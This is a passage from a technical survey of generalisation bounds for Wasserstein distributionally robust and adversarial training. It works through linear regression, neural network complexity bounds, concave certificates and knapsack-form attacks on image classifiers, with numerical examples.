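The exponential arises because logistic loss has almost no curvature at large margins. The exponent should contain the largest norm rather than its square, which would make the exponent depend on the unit of measurement. Even with this correction, weight norms between 1 and 5 and $D=1$ give an estimate for $\lambda_{\rm low}$ of about 0.0008. With $\rho_{\rm crit}=1$, the required sample size then exceeds $10^{17}$. Le and Malick point out that, in the logistic case with normalised data, their constants match those of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, whose assumptions also keep the weights away from zero. The agreement suggests that the general proof loses little compared with the specialised one, but both results are far from that of the order-1 calculation, which needs no lower bound on the curvature.

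### Regression with a radius that ignores the noise level

General theorems usually assume a bounded sample space or a loss of limited slope, and squared loss on unbounded data has neither. Stefansson and colleagues use their formula for the robust risk, with a separate movement $t_i$ for each example, to analyse this case directly for every order $p\ge2$. They assume outputs $y_i=x_i^\top\theta^\star+e_i$ with noise $e_i$, and study the in-sample error of the trained weights $\hat\theta$,

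$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(x_i^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)\big)^2.$$

This quantity measures how well the model would predict new outputs at the *same* inputs, so a bound on it is weaker than a bound on population risk.

The proof starts from the fact that the robust risk of $\hat\theta$ is no higher than that of $\theta^\star$. With $1/p+1/q=1$, write $\bar e_q=(\frac1n\sum_i|e_i|^q)^{1/q}$ for the average size of the noise. Hölder's inequality shows that the adversary raises the mean squared error of $\theta^\star$ by at most $2\varepsilon\bar e_q\|\theta^\star\|_*+\varepsilon^2\|\theta^\star\|_*^2$. Expanding the squared residuals of $\hat\theta$ then leaves one term that could cause overfitting, the correlation between the noise and the features. The radius keeps it under control if

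$$\varepsilon>\frac{2}{\bar e_q}\,\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e_ix_i\Big\|,$$

and the in-sample error is then at most $6\varepsilon\bar e_q\|\theta^\star\|_*+2\varepsilon^2\|\theta^\star\|_*^2$.

If the noise consisted of random signs, the threshold would be $2\|\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\|$. Its mean is twice the Rademacher complexity of the weights with unit dual norm, which is the same radius that covered the sampling error in classification. The threshold does not depend on the noise level, because doubling the noise doubles both $\bar e_q$ and the correlation. This independence was already known for the square-root Lasso (order 2) and pointwise adversarial training (order $\infty$), and Stefansson and colleagues prove it for all orders in between. For Gaussian noise, features between $-1$ and 1, and an attack bounded in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, a radius of about $3.5\sqrt{\log(d/\gamma)/n}$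 is large enough with probability at least $1-4\gamma$.

For $d=784$, $n=60{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.01$, this radius is 0.049. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and $\|\theta^\star\|_1=4$, the bound at order 2 is 0.66. The bound is of no use here, because ordinary least squares has an expected in-sample error of $0.25\times784/60{,}000\approx0.003$. It can be informative when features outnumber examples. With a million features and fewer than a million examples, least squares can fit the noise perfectly and has an error of 0.25, while the bound falls below 0.25 at about 590,000 examples.

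A second theorem improves the rate from $n^{-1/2}$ to $n^{-1}$ if $\theta^\star$ has few non-zero entries and the features are not too strongly correlated. In a simulation with ten independent features, five of them with weight 3, the errors fall as $1/n$ for orders 2, 3, 6 and $\infty$. However, the theorem's constant is large. For this simulation at order 2 and with 95% confidence, the bound is roughly $9\times10^8/n$, whereas least squares has an expected error of $2.5/n$. In a second simulation, with two correlated features, the error falls only as $n^{-1/2}$. The predicted rates are the same for every order, and Stefansson and colleagues leave open whether the choice of order greatly changes the clean error in some problems.

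### As many features as examples

A practitioner cannot use upper bounds with such constants to find the best radius. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler, 2022) calculates the error itself, under much stronger assumptions. It assumes that the number of features $d$ and the number of examples $n$ grow together at a fixed ratio, and that the features are independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$. For Wasserstein orders 1 and 2, the normalised squared error $\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_2^2/d$ then converges to a fixed value. With these features, it equals the model's excess squared prediction error on new inputs drawn from the population.

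The radius in this analysis is $\varepsilon_0/\sqrt n$ for a constant $\varepsilon_0$. The weight norm $\|\theta^\star\|_2$ grows as $\sqrt d$, so the product of radius and norm stays at a constant size. The proof uses the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, which replaces an optimisation problem containing a large random matrix with a simpler one that has the same limit. For order 1, the simpler problem has at most four scalar variables. Order 2 requires two such problems and an upper limit on $d/n$, but one problem in three variables is enough if a fixed multiplier replaces the fixed budget.

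Solving the small problem for a range of $\varepsilon_0$ shows which radius gives the lowest error for a given loss, noise distribution and ratio $d/n$. The choice matters in this regime because unregularised least squares with twice as many examples as features has an excess error equal to the noise variance, which makes its total error double the minimum. The best radius depends on the distributions of the noise and the true weights, which a user must know or estimate, and the method gives no confidence level for a finite sample. Aolaritei and colleagues report simulations in which the formulas remain accurate for non-Gaussian features.

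Blanchet and colleagues give a different justification for a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$. When the number of features is fixed, a ball of this radius contains, with high probability, a distribution with the same best model as $P$, even if the ball does not contain $P$ itself.

### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

When the radius matches a real attacker instead of shrinking as the sample grows, the model with the lowest attacked risk can differ from the one with the lowest clean risk, even with unlimited data. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* studies this difference for Wasserstein attacks of order 2. For linear regression with Euclidean distances, minimising weighted sums of clean and attacked risk gives the best achievable combinations of the two.

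Suppose there is one feature with variance 1, a true weight of 1, noise with standard deviation 0.5 and $\varepsilon=0.4$. The least-squares weight of 1 has a clean risk of 0.25 and, by the closed form for squared loss, an attacked risk of 0.81. A weight of 0.78 minimises the attacked risk, at 0.74, but raises the clean risk to 0.30. More data would not remove this trade-off, because both risks are calculated over the population.

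Classification can avoid the conflict. For two Gaussian classes and the 0–1 loss, the same study finds a linear classifier that minimises both clean and attacked risk when the attack uses Euclidean distance. If the classes are spherical, this is because the distances from the examples to the decision boundary have the same spread for every direction of the weights, and the direction that joins the two centres maximises their average. That lowers the error rate with and without an attack. When the attack is instead limited by the largest change in any coordinate, the distance to the boundary depends on the sum of absolute weights, and the best direction under attack can shift towards the features in which the two centres differ most.

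## Neural network classes and the role of norms, width and depth

An attack lowers every margin of a linear model by the same known amount. A neural network applies several linear maps in turn, with a nonlinear step between them:

$$f(x)=A_h\,s\big(A_{h-1}\,s(\cdots s(A_1x)\cdots)\big).$$

Each matrix $A_k$ holds the weights of one layer. The activation function $s$ acts on each coordinate separately, never decreases, and has slope at most 1 and $s(0)=0$, as the ReLU does. The depth $h$ is the number of matrices, and the width $m$ is the largest number of units in a hidden layer. The effect of an attack now depends jointly on the input and all the weights, and in general has no closed form.

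A network with two hidden units is enough to compare the methods:

$$g(x)=\max\{0,\,x_1+x_2\}-\max\{0,\,x_1\}.$$

Near the point $(5,5)$, both units are active and $g(x)=x_2$, so an attack that moves each coordinate by at most 0.1 can lower the score by at most 0.1. The methods below give 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 for this maximum decrease.

### How the inner maximum blocks the usual proof

The usual bounds on the Rademacher complexity of networks remove one layer at a time. Let the last layer add up hidden units $s(u_j(x))$ with weights $b_j$. Then

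$$\sum_i\sigma_i\sum_j b_j\,s(u_j(x_i))=\sum_j b_j\sum_i\sigma_i\,s(u_j(x_i))\le\|b\|_1\max_j\Big|\sum_i\sigma_i\,s(u_j(x_i))\Big|.$$

A contraction inequality removes $s$, because applying a function of slope at most 1 improves how well a class can match random signs by at most a constant factor. This leaves a sum of the same kind with one layer fewer. After the last step, only a linear class remains, multiplied by the norms of the layers above it.

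Under a pointwise attack, the score of a positive example becomes

$$\inf_{\|w\|\le\varepsilon}\sum_j b_j\,s(u_j(x_i+w)).$$

The same perturbation $w$ applies to all the units, and the best $w$ depends on the weights of every layer. The infimum of a sum is not the sum of the infima, so we can no longer swap the two sums. To lower $g$, the adversary would decrease $x_1$ to lower the first unit and increase $x_1$ to raise the second, which has a negative weight, but a single perturbation cannot do both.

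### A separate attack on every path

Khim and Loh restore the layer-by-layer proof by making the adversary stronger. Their "tree transform" allows a different perturbation for every path that runs from a first-layer unit through one unit in each later layer to the output. The adversary's best perturbation on each path shifts the input of the first-layer unit by $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of that unit's weights, up or down depending on the sign of the later weights. In $g$, the first unit falls by 0.2 and the second rises by 0.1, so the score falls by 0.3.

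The loss of the transformed network is a surrogate: for any loss that falls as the margin grows, it is at least as large as the adversarial loss. The Rademacher complexity of the transformed networks is at most

$$\Big(\prod_{k=2}^{h}\|A_k\|_\infty\Big)\big(a\,r+\varepsilon\,a_*\big)\,\frac{\sqrt{2(h-1)\log2}+1}{\sqrt n},$$

with each norm at its largest value in the class. Here $\|A_k\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit of layer $k$, and $r$ is the largest Euclidean length of an input. The numbers $a$ and $a_*$ bound the Euclidean length and the dual norm of the weights into any first-layer unit. (Khim and Loh use the norm of the whole first-layer matrix for $a$, but their proof needs only its longest row.)

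For four-layer networks with sums of at most 2 in the last three layers, $a=1$, and $n=60{,}000$ images of 784 pixels and Euclidean length 10, the complexity is at most 0.99 without an attack and 1.27 when the attack may change each pixel by up to 0.1. The attack adds 28%, but the risk bound contains twice the complexity, so it is vacuous in both cases for losses between 0 and 1. Depth appears explicitly only as a square root, and width does not appear. With $K$ classes and a margin loss that falls to zero at margin $\gamma$, the factor of 2 in the risk bound becomes $8K/\gamma$.

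The surrogate itself can be very loose in deep networks. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, object that its slack grows exponentially with depth, and an example bears them out. Let ten successive layers of two units all have the matrix

$$\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

and let the output read the first unit. Two such layers cancel each other, and when $x_1>x_2>0$ every unit stays active, so the network simply returns $x_1$. A small attack of size $\varepsilon$ on each coordinate lowers the score by $\varepsilon$. The tree transform lowers it by $(\sqrt2)^{10}\varepsilon=32\varepsilon$, and with twenty layers by $1{,}024\varepsilon$.

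Khim and Loh also consider the surrogate too computationally demanding to train on large networks, because the number of paths is the product of the layer widths. But an algorithm doesn't need to enumerate the paths. The shift on a path depends only on its first-layer unit and on one sign, so two values per unit are enough, an upper and a lower one. Practitioners call this interval bound propagation, and it takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

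### A convex relaxation for one hidden layer

Yin and colleagues use a different surrogate, which Raghunathan and colleagues had proposed for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit is either on or off. If unit $j$ has input weights $w_j$ and output weight $v_j$, an attack on the largest coordinate can change the score by at most

$$\varepsilon\,\max_{q_j\in\{0,1\},\ t_i\in\{-1,1\}}\ \sum_j q_jv_j\,w_j^\top t.$$

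Here $q$ records which units are on, and $t$ gives the direction in which each coordinate moves. Searching all combinations is infeasible for large networks. Substituting $q_j=(1+r_j)/2$ with $r_j=\pm1$ turns the sum into a sum of products of pairs of signs. The relaxation allows any positive semidefinite matrix with diagonal entries at most 1 in place of the matrix of these products. The resulting problem is convex, and its value is at least as large as that of the original.

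For $g$, the relaxation gives 0.2, which is the largest slope of $g$ anywhere times 0.1. The slope reaches 2 only where $x_1<0<x_1+x_2$, but the relaxation uses this value wherever the example lies.

The matrix printed by Yin and colleagues mistakenly attaches the on-or-off choice to the input coordinates instead of the hidden units. For the single unit $\max\{0,x_1-x_2\}$, the printed formula allows a change of at most $\varepsilon$, but moving both coordinates by $\varepsilon$ in opposite directions can change the unit by $2\varepsilon$. Attaching the choice to the hidden units corrects the surrogate and does not change the complexity term in their theorem.

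That theorem bounds the error rate under attack by the fraction of training examples whose surrogate margin is at most $\gamma$, plus a complexity term. The attack's share of this term is

$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,b_1b_2}{\gamma\sqrt n},$$

where $b_1$ is the sum of all absolute weights in the first layer and $b_2$ adds up the Euclidean norms of the output weights for each class. Neither the input dimension nor the width appears, except through these norms. Yin and colleagues conclude that limiting the sum of absolute weights may help robust generalisation, as it does for linear models.

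The part of the bound that remains without an attack is far larger. Its constant is $60\log n$ times the logarithm of twice the largest layer size, counting the inputs and outputs as layers. No choice of weights makes this part small enough to be useful at ordinary sample sizes. If all images have the same length, the largest possible margin is $\sqrt2$ times that length times the product of the two layers' spectral norms. A matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch a vector in Euclidean length. If $\gamma$ is above this margin, every training example counts as an error. Even with $\gamma$ equal to this margin, 784 pixels and at most 784 hidden units, the complexity term exceeds 1 until $n$ reaches about 300 million.

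Khim and Loh point out that neither surrogate always gives the lower loss. The relaxation lowers every example's margin by an amount set by the class with the most sensitive score, even when that class is not a close rival. In one version of their three-class example, the tree transform lowers the margin by $132\varepsilon$ and the relaxation by $264\varepsilon$. Their example for the opposite case does not work because it leaves the first class out of a maximum, but a working example can be built from $g$. If two classes have scores $g$ and $-g$, then at $(5,5)$ the relaxation lowers the margin by $4\varepsilon$ and the tree transform by $6\varepsilon$.

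Yin and colleagues also prove a lower bound for networks of any depth. If the product of the layers' spectral norms can be as large as $B$, the adversarial Rademacher complexity is at least a constant times $\varepsilon B\sqrt{d/n}$. A simple construction proves such a bound with an explicit constant. Since $\max\{0,u\}-\max\{0,-u\}=u$, a network with two units per hidden layer can pass a linear score through unchanged, so the class contains every linear classifier of Euclidean norm up to $B/2$. The lower bound for linear classes then gives $\varepsilon B\sqrt d/(4\sqrt{2n})$, which is $0.002B$ for 784 pixels, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $n=60{,}000$. Without an attack, the upper bound that Yin and colleagues quote from Bartlett and colleagues depends on the dimension only logarithmically.

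### Bounds on the adversarial loss itself

A surrogate bound is small only if the surrogate's training loss is small, and adversarial training minimises a different loss. Awasthi and colleagues bound the adversarial loss directly for binary classification with one hidden layer. Mustafa and colleagues report that this bound grows as $\sqrt{dm}$ for input dimension $d$ and $m$ hidden units, whereas Chu reports $m\sqrt d$. The smaller rate is the square root of the number of first-layer weights, as a covering argument over the parameter space would give.

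Xiao and colleagues (2022) extended direct bounds to deep networks. According to Chu, their bound on the complexity that an attack adds contains the factor

$$\frac{m\sqrt{h\log h}}{\sqrt n},$$

multiplied by the layer norms and by the diameter of the data plus $\varepsilon$. This again resembles a parameter count, since $h$ square layers of width $m$ have $hm^2$ weights. With four layers of width 1,024 and $n=60{,}000$, the factor alone is 9.8.

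Mustafa and colleagues replace most of the dependence on width with a dependence on norms. They place a grid on the set of allowed perturbations. Suppose the loss changes by at most $c$ per unit of perturbation, and every allowed perturbation lies within $u/(2c)$ of a grid point. If the losses $f_1$ and $f_2$ of two networks differ by at most $u/2$ at every grid perturbation of an example $x$, then

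$$\max_w f_1(x+w)\;\le\;\max_{\text{grid}}f_1(x+w)+\frac u2\;\le\;\max_{\text{grid}}f_2(x+w)+u\;\le\;\max_w f_2(x+w)+u.$$

A cover of the ordinary losses on the enlarged set of examples is therefore a cover of the adversarial losses on the original sample. The enlarged set is very large, because a grid on a $d$-dimensional cube has about $(2\varepsilon c/u)^d$ points. But known covers for networks with limited norms grow only with the logarithm of the number of examples. The grid multiplies this logarithm by about $d$, which increases the final bound by a factor of about $\sqrt d$.

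For deep networks the resulting complexity term is

$$\frac{C\,h\,(r+\varepsilon\sqrt d)}{\gamma\sqrt n}\Big(\prod_{k=1}^h s_k\Big)\Big(\sum_{k=1}^h\frac{a_k^2}{s_k^2}\Big)^{1/2}\sqrt T\,\log n,$$

where $s_k$ bounds the spectral norm of layer $k$, $a_k$ bounds the square root of its sum of squared weights, $C$ is an unspecified constant, and $T$ is a logarithm that includes the size of the grid. The number of classes and the width enter $T$ only through their logarithms. The width can return through $a_k/s_k$, however, which may be as large as $\sqrt m$. The depth contributes the factor $h$, at least a further $\sqrt h$ from the sum, and the product of spectral norms.

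An example is a four-layer network of width 1,024 with $s_k=1$, $a_k^2=10$, images of length 10, $\gamma=1$ and $n=60{,}000$. If all unspecified constants are set to 1, $\sqrt T$ is about 6 without an attack and 119 when each of 784 pixels may change by 0.1. The whole term is about 1,700, so the theorem shows how the bound depends on these quantities but does not give a usable number.

The grid also works for attacks other than added perturbations of limited norm. Mustafa and colleagues apply it to rotations and shears, which can change a single pixel by its full range while leaving the picture easy to recognise. Four numbers describe such a transformation of a two-dimensional image, so the exponent in the grid size drops from 784 to 4, and $\sqrt T$ in the same example is about 12. The factor $r+\varepsilon\sqrt d$ also reduces to $r$, because these transformations hardly change the length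 of the image vector, although a zoom that enlarges a bright area could.

They also obtain a faster rate, of order $1/n$ up to logarithms, when the loss is smooth and the adversarial training loss is zero. Because of the constants, this rate helps only when $n is large. Their example is the smoothed margin loss defined by Reeve and Kaban. With this loss and $\gamma=1$, one term in the bound exceeds 1 until $n$ passes five million, even for a class with zero complexity.

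The five approaches differ as follows, for attacks that limit the largest change to any coordinate:

| Bound | Loss it controls | Depth | Width | Input dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khim and Loh | Tree surrogate | $\sqrt h$ and the layer norms | Only through norms | Up to $\sqrt d$, through first-layer weights |
| Yin and colleagues | Convex surrogate | One hidden layer | Logarithm and norms | Logarithm and norms |
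| Awasthi and colleagues | Adversarial loss | One hidden layer | $\sqrt m$ or $m$, by different accounts | At least $\sqrt d$ |
| Xiao and colleagues | Adversarial loss | $\sqrt{h\log h}$ and the layer norms | $m$ | Through the diameter of the data |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Adversarial loss | At least $h^{3/2}$ and the layer norms | Logarithm and norms | $\sqrt d$ from the grid, and up to $\sqrt d$ from the norms |

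### Finite-order Wasserstein attacks on networks

All of these bounds concern pointwise attacks, the case $p=\infty$. For finite orders, the covering bounds of Lee and Raginsky apply to any class with a finite entropy integral, including networks with bounded parameters, but they grow with the number of parameters. A network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,024 units and ten outputs has 2.9 million weights. If we cover it in the same way as the 100-parameter class used earlier, its entropy integral is about 1,900. The complexity term is then about 180 at $n=60{,}000$ and falls below 1 only after two billion examples.

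An alternative is to lay the grid of Mustafa and colleagues over the whole of a bounded input space instead of a small ball around each example. The grid then turns a norm-based cover on finitely many points into a cover in the largest-difference norm, as required for the penalised losses. The entropy integral must stop at a small positive scale to avoid diverging. Width then matters mainly through the norms, but the factor of $\sqrt d$ remains, and counting parameters gives a smaller figure in the numerical example above.

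A cruder method avoids adversarial complexity altogether. If the loss changes no faster than the score, its slope in the input is at most the product of the layer norms,

$$\Pi(f)=\prod_{k=1}^h\|A_k\|.$$

The norm of each layer has to match the attack: it is the spectral norm for Euclidean distances, and the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit for changes limited in the largest coordinate. Since a Wasserstein attack of any order raises the risk by at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest slope,

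$$R_{\varepsilon,p}(P,f)\;\le\;R(P,f)+\varepsilon\,\Pi(f)\;\le\;R(\hat P_n,f)+\text{ordinary generalisation gap}+\varepsilon\,\Pi(f).$$

Only the ordinary gap needs a statistical argument. The last term is a property of the trained weights.

The two layers of $g$ each have norm 2, so the certificate allows the loss to rise by $4\times0.1=0.4$. Using the true largest slope would give 0.2. For the hinge loss, unbounded inputs and a sample consisting of the point $(5,5)$ with label $+1$, the exact rise at order 1 is 0.1. The product of the norms is loose because a layer's output need not lie in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

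The choice of norm can matter more than this slack. In the ten-layer example above, every layer has spectral norm 1, so the certificate for a Euclidean attack is $\varepsilon$. For an attack measured by its largest coordinate, the product of the same layers' norms is 32.

### Concave certificates

Chu replaces the single slope with a curve. For each training example, the growth function

$$\Delta_i(t)=\sup_{d(z',z_i)\le t}\{f(z')-f(z_i)\}$$

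gives the most the loss can rise when the example moves a distance of at most $t$. Let $C_p$ be the smallest concave function of the transport cost $u=t^p$ that is nowhere below the largest of the $\Delta_i(u^{1/p})$. Chu's Theorem 1 states that, for finite $p$,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_{t\ge\varepsilon}\Big(\frac\varepsilon t\Big)^p\Delta_i(t)\;\le\;R_{\varepsilon,p}(\hat P_n,f)-R(\hat P_n,f)\;\le\;C_p(\varepsilon^p).$$

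The lower bound corresponds to an attack that moves a fraction $(\varepsilon/t)^p$ of an example's mass a distance $t$, at a transport cost of $\varepsilon^p$. For the upper bound, moving mass at a transport cost of $u$ per unit raises the loss on that mass by at most $C_p(u)$. Because $C_p$ is concave, Jensen's inequality bounds the average increase in loss by $C_p$ evaluated at the average transport cost. The loss need not be convex, differentiable or Lipschitz.

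The hinge classifier with margins of 11 and $\|\theta\|_*=4$ shows how much this can tighten the bound. Its growth function is zero up to $t=2.5$ and $4t-10$ after that. At order 2 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, we plot the growth function against $t^2$. The steepest line from the origin to the curve touches it at $t=5$, where the loss has risen by 10 and $t^2=25$. Both bounds are therefore $0.01\times10/25=0.004$, the exact value found earlier, whereas the slope certificate gives 0.4. The upper bound is exact whenever all examples share one growth function.

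A single fragile example can make the upper bound uninformative. Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 images correctly, with one image at distance 0.001 from the nearest error and the others at distance 1. For Wasserstein perturbations of order 2 with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the robust error rate is 0.0101, and Chu's lower bound matches it to four decimal places. The upper bound is 1, because it is computed as if every image were at distance 0.001 from an error.

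Computing growth functions exactly is usually infeasible for networks, so Chu introduces an "adversarial score", a non-decreasing concave function $F$ such that moving any input by $t$ changes a layer's output by at most $F(t)$. If one layer has score $F_1$ and the next has score $F_2$, their composition has score $F_2(F_1(t))$. A similar rule covers products of bounded layers, as in the attention mechanism of language models.

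For linear layers, ReLUs and the cross-entropy loss, the score is the slope times $t$, so the bound for an ordinary ReLU classifier is still the product of norms. Saturating activations give tighter bounds. For the hyperbolic tangent and changes limited in their largest coordinate, the score is $2\tanh(t/2)$, which is close to $t$ for small changes and never exceeds 2. In a network with two tanh layers whose absolute weights sum to 3 for each unit, and an output layer whose weights sum to 5, the product of norms bounds the change in output by 4.5 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, and the score bounds it by 4.19. If the hidden sums are 30 instead, the bounds are 450 and 10. The improvement is much larger, but 10 is the full range of the output, so the certificate is trivial.

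Normalisation layers, which rescale a vector to a standard length, benefit more from this method. Their formula contains a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the slope near the origin is one over the square root of this constant. With a constant of $10^{-5}$ and 1,024 units, when the input moves by a Euclidean distance of 1, the slope bounds the change in output by 316, while the score bounds it by 63. The method also gives finite values for losses with infinite slope, such as the square root of the absolute error, for which the score is $\sqrt t$.

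To turn the certificate into a generalisation bound, Chu assumes that the ball around the sample contains the true distribution. Then for every model in the class

$$R(P,f)-R(\hat P_n,f)\;\le\;\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}C_1(\varepsilon),$$

where $C_1$ is the concave majorant of the model $f$ at order 1. Chu names the right-hand side the concave complexity of the class. For networks, any adversarial score can stand in for $C_1$, and neither the width nor the number of layers appears as a separate factor. An attack at test time does not enlarge the slope-based version, because the worst loss within a fixed distance of an input has the same largest slope as the loss itself.

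This is a sharper form of the coverage argument, so $\varepsilon$ must exceed the Wasserstein distance between the sample and $P$, which can fall as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$. Chu accepts this trade-off and illustrates it with a network the size of GPT-3, which has 96 layers of width 12,288. With a billion examples, a width and depth factor from standard Rademacher bounds is about 365, while $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.998 in 12,288 dimensions. But the 0.998 omits both the rate's constant and the slope of the loss. If the data were uniform on the unit cube, the Wasserstein distance would be about 44.

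With 60,000 examples in the 784-dimensional cube, the radius must be at least 10.5, so a slope-based bound on the gap falls to 0.1 only if the slope of the loss is below 0.01. The losses at two random points of the cube would then differ by at most about 0.11 on average, and the network's output would hardly depend on its input.

### Width and depth inside the norms

Chu's Theorem 2 compares the adversarial Rademacher complexity with the ordinary one. The worst loss within $\varepsilon$ of an example is the ordinary loss plus the growth function at $\varepsilon$. The complexity of a sum is at most the sum of the complexities, so the two differ by at most the complexity of the class of growth functions, and this in turn is at most

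$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Delta_i(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\varepsilon\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Pi(f).$$

A further factor of $1/\sqrt n$ appears if every example has the same growth function, as for linear scores, but it does not appear for networks in general.

In the network example, Chu replaces $\varepsilon$ with $n^{-1/d}$ and compares the resulting 0.998 with a factor of 8.13 from the bound of Xiao and colleagues, again for a network of GPT-3's size. This substitution confuses two radii. A radius chosen to cover the true distribution may shrink as data accumulate, but in Theorem 2 $\varepsilon$ is the distance by which the attacker can move an input, which does not depend on the amount of training data. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a norm product of 1, the bound on the complexity gap is 0.1 whether there are a thousand training examples or a billion.

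For networks, this use of Theorem 2 is also never better than the simple slope certificate. A risk bound contains twice the complexity, so the theorem leads to

$$\text{attacked training loss}+2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal F)+2\varepsilon\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Pi(f)+\text{confidence term}.$$

Adding the slope certificate to the ordinary bound gives the sum of the *clean* training loss, the same complexity and confidence terms, and a single $\varepsilon\,\Pi(f)$ term, evaluated only for the trained network. Each term is no larger than its counterpart in the bound being compared.

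The bounds are independent of width and depth only while the norms stay fixed, and in practice the norms change with the architecture. If every layer has a spectral norm of 1.1, the product over 96 layers is about 9,400. If every layer has a norm of 0.9, the product is about 0.00004, and the network's output barely changes with its input. The product avoids both extremes only when the norms are very close to 1.

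The effect of width also depends on how the attack is measured. A common initialisation for ReLU networks draws the weights of a square layer of width $m$ independently with variance $2/m$. The spectral norm is then about 2.8 at any width, but the absolute weights into a unit sum to about $1.13\sqrt m$, or 36 at width 1,024. Over four layers of that width, the product of the layer norms is about 64 for an attack measured by its Euclidean norm and 1.7 million for one measured by its largest coordinate. Doubling the width quadruples the product for the largest-coordinate attack and leaves the Euclidean one unchanged.

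## Comparison with generalisation theory for attacks on single inputs

A Wasserstein adversary of radius $\varepsilon$ can carry out any pointwise attack of the same radius, so an upper bound on the Wasserstein robust risk of any order is also an upper bound on the pointwise risk. The looseness of this bound depends on how many inputs lie just beyond the pointwise attacker's reach.

Consider two classifiers. Classifier A labels every input correctly, but each input is only $1.1\varepsilon$ away from the nearest misclassified one. Classifier B errs on 10% of inputs, and the rest are $10\varepsilon$ away from the nearest misclassified input. Their error rates under attack are:

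| Adversary with radius $\varepsilon$ | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0% | 10% |
| Order 2 | 83% | 11% |
| Order 1 | 91% | 20% |

On a test set of 100 images, the order-2 adversary uses its whole budget to push one image across B's decision boundary, so B's order-2 error rate is only one percentage point above its pointwise rate. The same budget pushes 83 images across A's boundary. A's order-2 error rate is therefore 83%, which is useless as a bound on its pointwise error rate of zero. Training against the order-2 adversary would also select B, which performs worse than A against a pointwise attacker.

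The converse fails for the same reason. Classifier A has no pointwise error at radius $\varepsilon$, but this does not rule out errors at inputs slightly further away, which a finite-order adversary can reach by leaving other inputs unchanged. A pointwise guarantee at a larger radius $R$ does help if the loss is between 0 and 1, because Markov's inequality then bounds the robust risk of order $p$ by the pointwise risk at $R$ plus $(\varepsilon/R)^p$. With $R$ just below $1.1\varepsilon$ for A and $10\varepsilon$ for B, this bound reproduces the finite-order values in the table. If the loss has no upper limit, no such conversion is possible, because moving a tiny mass far enough can increase the risk without limit.

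Bounds on the generalisation *gap* under Wasserstein attacks do not carry over to pointwise attacks, or vice versa. For linear classifiers with hinge loss and unbounded inputs, an order-1 Wasserstein attack leaves the gap unchanged, while a pointwise attack can widen it.

The pointwise theory also assumes less. It needs no multiplier and no control of the models far from the data, and it allows almost any set of changes, including rotations. The finite-order theory, however, covers rare large changes and shifts of the whole distribution. A large fixed multiplier also makes the worst input easy to compute for smooth losses.

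### Zero-one error as a knapsack problem

Many finite-order theorems assume a loss with bounded slope, but the error rate comes from the 0–1 loss, which jumps at the decision boundary. Its maximum slope is therefore infinite, and so is the slope certificate. Away from the boundary its gradient is zero, so the first-order formula predicts no damage at any radius. The entropy integral, which is computed from covering numbers, is also infinite for every infinite class of classifiers, because two classifiers that disagree on even one input differ by 1 in the largest-difference norm.

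The worst case on a sample is still simple to find. Let $r_i$ be the distance from a correctly classified example to the nearest misclassified input. Moving the whole example there raises the error rate by $1/n$ and uses $r_i^p/n$ of the budget $\varepsilon^p$. This is a fractional knapsack problem with divisible items of equal value but different weights. The best strategy is to move the examples with the smallest $r_i$ first, and to move only part of the last one if the remaining budget doesn't cover all of it.

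Suppose a classifier gets one of ten examples wrong, four others have distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the rest are at distance 1 or more. At order 2 with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the squared distances moved can total at most 0.1. Moving the two nearest examples uses 0.05, and the remaining 0.05 is enough to move 56% of the third, whose squared distance is 0.09. The robust error rate is therefore 36% at order 2 and 48% at order 1, compared with 20% under a pointwise attack.

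For linear classifiers, a generalisation bound follows from the same distances. The distance to the boundary is the margin divided by $\|\theta\|_*$, so at order 1 the penalised 0–1 loss is

$$\min\Big\{1,\ \max\Big\{0,\ 1-\lambda\,\frac{y\,\theta^\top x}{\|\theta\|_*}\Big\}\Big\}.$$

This is a ramp function that equals 1 for errors and falls linearly to 0 at distance $1/\lambda$ from the boundary. Its slope in the normalised margin is $\lambda$, so the Rademacher complexity of the class of ramp losses is at most $\lambda$ times that of linear functions whose weights have unit dual norm. With Euclidean distances, inputs of length 10, $n=60{,}000$, $\lambda=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the error rate on new data under attack exceeds the average ramp loss on the training set by at most 0.20, with 95% confidence. Half of this bound comes from the budget term $\lambda\varepsilon$. For networks,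 distances to the boundary are hard to compute.

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, use the knapsack form, which they credit to Ho-Nguyen and Wright, to build a stronger attack. For each image, they follow the gradient that raises a rival label's score relative to the true label's until the prediction changes. They then bisect the last step to get close to the boundary, and solve a linear programme to determine how much of each image's mass to move to each candidate input. Because this attack is valid, it gives a lower bound on the robust error rate.

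They tested 18 published models on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. One 18-layer CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 84.6%. At a radius of 8/255 in the largest coordinate, the pointwise version of the attack reduced its accuracy to 58.5%, the order-2 version to 25.2% and the order-1 version to 12.9%. AutoAttack, a standard combination of pointwise attacks, reduced it to 55.5%. Any valid upper bound on this network's order-2 error on the test set must therefore be at least 74.8%, whereas the strongest pointwise attack in the comparison found an error of 44.5%. The true finite-order errors may be higher, because the search extends only four radii from each image.

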